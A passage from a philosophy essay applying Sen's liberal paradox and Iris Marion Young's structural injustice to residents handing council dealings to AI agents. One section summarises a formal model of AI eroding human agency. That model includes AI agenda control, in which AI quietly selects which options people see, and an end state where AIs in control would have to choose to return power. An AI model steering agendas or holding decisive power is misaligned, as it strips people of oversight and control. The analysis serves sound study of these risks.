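Society must therefore prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, so whichever outcome it picks, it must prefer another. If Ann and Ben make their own choices, Ann declines an agent and Ben signs up. The result is *b*, which both rank below *a*.

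Sen's own example had the same rankings. Prude would like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out that the story could also allow both of them to read the book. Adding the equivalent fourth outcome for Ann and Ben, in which both hand off, would not remove the conflict. If Ann likes that outcome least and Ben likes it most, Ann still declines, Ben still signs up, and both would still prefer *a* to the result.

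The council example contains a much longer circle. Suppose the residents sign up one at a time. Each has the right to decide on their own handoff and prefers to make it, so society must rank one handoff above none, two above one, and so on up to 1,000. But every resident prefers no handoffs (which leaves them at 0) to 1,000 (which leaves them at −5), so society must also rank none above 1,000. If the shared loss were 0.004, this circle would disappear because everyone would prefer 1,000 handoffs to none. The conflict between Ann and Ben would remain because it doesn't depend on a loss of influence.

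### Ways out of the paradox

One way out is to deny that people have a right to make choices that affect others. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued in 1971 that liberalism implies no presumption in favour of individual choice in such cases. Sen's reply (1971), also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that liberalism would then protect an action only if nobody objected to it, and would have no bearing on privacy or the rights of minorities. That seems right about Ann and Ben, who merely dislike each other's choices, but less convincing about the council, where each handoff takes something from the neighbours. A defender of personal liberty could accept some limits there.

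Another way out is to give up condition U by assuming that people don't have such troublesome preferences. On Philip Pettit's "republican" idea of freedom, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Republican?* concludes that this idea faces a version of the same paradox and cannot easily escape it by ruling out troublesome preferences. Residents who lose influence through their neighbours' handoffs will have preferences about those handoffs too.

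The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) that people can trade their rights away. If Ann uses her right to choose *c* over *a*, Ben will use his to move from *c* to *b*, which Ann likes even less than *a*. She is therefore better off waiving her right. Without it, *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, so there is no longer a circle and *a* comes first. In practice, Ann would agree to use an agent if Ben promised not to.

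Sen doubted that such deals solve the problem. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he pointed out that someone would have to check that Prude was reading the book and not just turning the pages, and that such policing would itself threaten liberty. He also thought people might not want the deal. Ben may wish Ann used an agent and still believe her choice is none of his business. The council faces a further difficulty, because two neighbours can bargain over a fence but 1,000 residents would need a rule that binds them all, which leads back to Hardin and Ostrom.

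In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick rejected Sen's description of rights, arguing that rights limit the options open to social choice rather than rank them. Once Ann has declined an agent and Ben has taken one, those facts are settled, and society may choose only among the possibilities that remain. This removes the contradiction, because society no longer has to rank *c* above *a*. Sen answered that the conflict remains, because Ann and Ben have still used their rights to reach *b* when both prefer *a*, so anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must judge *b* worse.

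Nozick has the better account of what Ann and Ben may do, and Sen is right about how to judge the result. The paradox does not show that *b* is illegitimate, because each neighbour decided only about their own letters, and their shared preference for *a* gives nobody permission to force an agent on Ann. Sen himself took the theorem as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle, which he thought could have illiberal consequences. But respecting each person's choice does not prove that people prefer the result. A defence of *b* has to rest on Ann and Ben's right to bring it about, even though both would rather have *a*.

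### Counting who can still decide

Sen's theorem belongs to social choice theory, a branch of mathematics that can also describe how people might lose the power to decide anything together. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this loss for the research organisation RAND in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

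They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Consider a planning committee of five people who decide by majority. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replaced two of the members, the number and size of the minimal coalitions would stay the same, but their composition would change a great deal, since only one would consist entirely of humans.

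Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways to this loss. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as when the city abolishes two of the five seats. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that make decisions, as in the committee with two AI members. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. The committee might keep all five human members while an AI selects the building plans they see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three, because people would not know which options they had missed.

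The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, so no other group can settle anything without it. In Sen's terms, a person outside that coalition would no longer decide even one pair of outcomes, so condition L would fail for them. People might move in this direction for good reasons, since the single agent in *Worse Together* usually served the group better than separate agents did.

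Boudreaux expects the end state to be hard to reverse. AIs in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be difficult. Boudreaux also thinks that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations could add up to this end state, as the council example suggests. But the work is a formal model and doesn't measure how much influence people have lost. It identifies what researchers would need to count, and Boudreaux and colleagues are now developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

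## Injustice without a wrongdoer: Iris Marion Young's argument

Many reasonable choices can add up to a result that everyone regrets. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that such a result can also be unjust, even if no one who contributed to it did anything wrong.

### Sandy's search for an apartment

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, an invented single mother of two. A developer buys the run-down city building where she rents, to turn it into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer to work. A rental agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few apartments near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She puts her savings into a down payment on a car so she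 can live further out. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work, where she will sleep in the living room. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. Sandy cannot pay it, and she and her children may soon be homeless.

Everyone Sandy dealt with acted lawfully, and most of them were decent to her. She also made her own choices, including buying the car. Young still concluded that Sandy suffers an injustice, because her trouble is neither her fault nor plain bad luck, like being struck by lightning. Anyone could predict that a city with this kind of housing market would have too few decent homes that people like Sandy can afford. Young knew that some people would dispute her conclusion, but she assumed it for the rest of the lecture.

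### What makes an injustice structural

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young defined structural injustice as a situation in which institutions and many people's actions together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same institutions and actions give other people power or plentiful resources. She distinguished this from individual wrongdoing, such as a landlord turning away Black tenants, and from deliberately repressive state policy, such as a law that keeps Black people out of certain neighbourhoods.

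Young used "structure" to mean rules, habits and resources, along with physical things like roads and rail lines. People keep structures going by acting within them. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people consider them safer and more comfortable. When many people act on that belief, better schools and shops open in the suburbs, while some city neighbourhoods decline. Nobody intends this result, but it limits the choices of the next person looking for a home.

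The council example fits this definition only in part. If all 1,000 residents hand off, they all lose equally, but Young's definition requires an arrangement to give some people power or advantages while it threatens others. The city would meet this condition if officials, or the firm that runs the agents, gained power over residents who could no longer challenge them. It would also meet it if the losses fell mainly on one group, such as people who cannot use an agent or have good reason not to trust one.

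### The last resident's choice

Young died in 2006 and never wrote about AI agents, but her argument helps explain what is troubling about the last resident's position. Once the other 999 have handed off, the last resident gets −9.99 by abstaining and −5 by joining. Joining is sensible and, in the ordinary sense, voluntary, but other people's handoffs have determined the options. The first resident to sign up was offered the same service under the same contract, but was choosing between 0 for abstaining and +4.99 for joining.

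Abstaining may become worse over time. Suppose the council has a counter where residents can argue their case in person, and closes it once most people use agents, because hardly anyone comes. Closing a little-used counter is a normal way to save money. If an abstainer loses another 3 points as a result and agent users lose nothing, the last resident must choose between abstaining at −12.99 and using an agent at −5. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to narrow firms' options in much the same way.

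By signing up, the last resident gives up any complaint against the firm for handling their letters, but can still complain about having only those two options. If Sandy had kept her savings, she would have signed the lease, and the landlord could fairly have held her to it, but her signature would not have shown that the housing market treated her fairly. Cohen's objection to Nozick was about third parties whose position gets worse because of other people's deals. Young's argument also covers people who signed a deal themselves.

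Young can call a result unjust without calling any of the choices that led to it wrong. When we blame someone, we usually compare what they did with what is normal and acceptable, but when we judge that there is structural injustice, we are saying that some of what people treat as normal is not acceptable. In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes the participants as "usually minding their own business and acting within accepted norms" (quoted in Herrmann 2026, *Liability, commitment and moral responsibility*). So an outcome can be legitimate in the sense that nobody wronged anybody, and still be illegitimate in the sense that it is unjust.

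### Responsibility without blame

Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It assigns responsibility to a person or organisation whose voluntary and informed act caused a harm, usually to punish them or make them pay compensation. Finding one party guilty tends to clear the others. Young thought law and morality needed this model, for example to punish a factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers.

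But the liability model does not explain why sweatshops are so common. The American retailer J.C. Penney had contracts with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. Factory owners could often say, with some truth, that a competitor would undercut them if they paid higher wages. Young wrote that if activists got one factory closed, two more were likely to open elsewhere.

She therefore added a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions help produce an unjust structure shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility is mainly about the future and doesn't imply blame. People can meet it only by acting together, though they have a lot of freedom in how. Victims share it too, partly because they often understand best how a proposed remedy would work.

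In her 2003 lecture, Young suggested that people work out their own share by considering their power, privilege, interest and connection to the injustice. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* sets out her final list, which replaced connection with collective ability. The four factors might apply to the council as follows.

| Factor | Who has more of it in the city |
|---|---|
| Power to change the structure | Officials, and the firm that runs the agents |
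| Privilege, or benefit from the structure | Residents who save a lot of time and seldom need the council |
| Interest in changing it | Abstainers, and anyone with a serious dispute |
| Collective ability to act | Members of an existing residents' association |

An abstainer who still writes to city hall is part of the structure too, so Young would give them a share of the responsibility. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* rejects her starting point, arguing that taking part in a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this responsibility. The objection has some merit, since a retired official who has no dealings with the council might know better than anyone how to keep the counter open. But Young's test explains why residents owe more to each other than to people in a distant city with the same problem.

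### Is it unjust if nobody did wrong?

A follower of Nozick would deny that Sandy suffers an injustice, because every step that led to her situation was just. Young's lecture does not refute this. Predictable social causes are not enough to make Sandy's trouble an injustice, because a café that closes when its customers start going to a better one across the street also closes from predictable social causes.

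Young's best reply is that all structures constrain people, and whether a structure is unjust depends on how it constrains them and what opportunities it leaves them. She agreed with Rawls that a society's main institutions should offer fair terms of cooperation. The café owner may have lost under terms that are fair to everyone, but this is much harder to say of a parent with a steady job who can't find a home. Nozick would answer that fair terms are those that respect people's rights. They therefore disagree about whether we can judge the rules by their results or can judge only what people do under them.

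Young's position is easier to defend for the council than for housing. The city decides how residents may lodge objections and whether to keep a counter open. These are public rules that apply to everyone, not terms that residents agreed privately with each other. Someone who thinks a free housing market needs no further justification can still ask whether a city treats people fairly if only those with an agent get a proper hearing.

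### Those who could have changed it

Other critics accept that Sandy suffers an injustice but think Young gave up too soon on finding who was responsible. Philosophy News' *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* asks which laws allowed a landlord to evict a mother of two, and why the welfare system did not protect her. It compares her with Toni, a British care worker whose agency does not pay for her travel between jobs. When Toni looks for something better, she must apply for more agency work or lose her benefits. No official meant to harm her, but specific rules keep her in agency work, and a legislature could change them.

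The political theorist Maeve McKeown criticizes Young more broadly for paying too little attention to power. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, explain McKeown's three categories of structural injustice. In a pure structural injustice, the harm comes from people acting in acceptable ways without meaning to exploit anyone. In an avoidable one, powerful agents could change the structure but fail to do so. McKeown puts homelessness here, because rich states can end it. In a deliberate one, powerful agents keep the unjust conditions in place for their own gain, as when multinational clothing companies lobby governments to keep wages low and threaten to leave if the governments refuse. McKeown holds that powerful agents have a moral responsibility to act in the avoidable and deliberate cases.

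The council could pass through all three. At first, perhaps nobody realises that residents are losing influence. Once officials know, and could keep the counter open or limit what agents may do, the injustice is avoidable. If the agent firm lobbied the council to close the counter, the injustice would be deliberate. The residents might have given the same consent in each case, so we cannot tell from their consent whether someone with power acted wrongly.

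The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a different objection in the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*. She argued that if people have a duty to work for change and do nothing, we should be able to blame them once the time for action has passed. Young wanted to avoid blame partly because people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which makes it harder to work together. This practical concern is a reason to be careful about voicing blame, but it does not show that nobody deserves it.

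A better defence of Young is that she left people free to decide how to meet their responsibility, so it is often unclear whether someone has neglected it. A resident who spends every weekend campaigning for better housing has a good excuse for not campaigning about the council. But Nussbaum seems right that a resident did wrong if they understood the problem, had time to spare and never supported any remedy, even if signing up was acceptable.

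In a conference paper, Russell (2026) recasts Young's political responsibility as "duties of superintendence", which are duties to monitor, evaluate and manage how social systems work in light of what justice requires. Citizens have these duties, and so do institutions, especially states and other powerful actors. If they fail in these duties, people may have a justified grievance even where no individual is to blame for directly causing the injustice.

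This proposal suits the council well because no resident can see the total effect of the handoffs, but the council can track it. If the council never checked, it could not defend itself by saying that every resident had agreed to their own handoff. The duty is demanding, though, and Russell's paper discusses the objection that it is too demanding. Residents with jobs and children can't monitor city hall closely, so officials would have to do most of the work, and residents would mainly have to make sure that somebody was doing it.

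### What writers on AI have used Young for

Most applications of Young to AI are about bias. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs accurately, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Its designers need not have intended this. Himmelreich and Lim argue that people can be responsible for fixing such problems without being to blame for them, just as someone who accidentally spills water on a friend's laptop should still pay for the repair.

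Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that correcting the algorithm is not enough, because bias comes from the way AI systems interact with existing inequalities. In the United States, research funding per patient is 3.4 times higher for cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, than for sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Such differences influence which problems developers work on. Lin and Chen conclude that everyone who takes part in the structure shares responsibility for reforming it. In these cases, however, hospitals and developers made the important choices, and the patients did not hand over any decisions.

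*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) comes closer to the subject of handing decisions to AI. Buddeberg says that AI has become almost impossible to avoid in many fields, and asks whether doctors who rely on AI diagnoses will still overrule them, or may lose their critical judgement altogether. Buddeberg calls for continuing public debate about which uses of AI people want, but doesn't discuss what a doctor's or patient's consent would justify. In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, Browne connects reliance on AI with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness. The book is mainly about how to govern new technologies, including through public bodies that include ordinary citizens.

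The closest parallel to the last resident comes from Branford and Kraft's study of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to rank AI models. A researcher may freely choose to compete on a popular benchmark, but one who refuses risks losing recognition and harming their career. Branford and Kraft think most researchers mean well, and they do not claim that anyone set up the system to cause harm. They still classify the injustice as avoidable, because well-funded companies could change how the field tests its models and continue to benefit from the current system. Their study does not discuss people who let AI make their decisions.

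### Blaming users

If structures are the problem, it may be a mistake to concentrate on the people who use AI. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that treating individual AI use as a moral failing takes responsibility away from companies and governments. They mention fans' backlash over Taylor Swift's alleged use of AI in a music video, and calls to save energy by being less polite to chatbots. Companies encourage this focus on individuals when they design a chatbot to sound confident but add a note to ask users to check its answers. An agent firm would do something similar if it answered complaints about the council by pointing out that every customer had ticked a box.

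Maitra and colleagues do not excuse every user. They think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented. They value people's decisions to go without AI, but do not think we should rely on those decisions. They also argue that talk of personal morality often crowds out talk of political change, because public debate has limited room. Their evidence comes from research on climate change, so it may not fully apply to AI.

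Their argument is compatible with Parfit's view that a single contribution can be wrong, since a resident might regret their own handoff and still work to change the council's rules. It also fits Young's view that users share responsibility, because she asked people to organise for change. Residents with and without agents could campaign together to reopen the counter and, as in Ostrom's villages, help write the rules for what agents may do.
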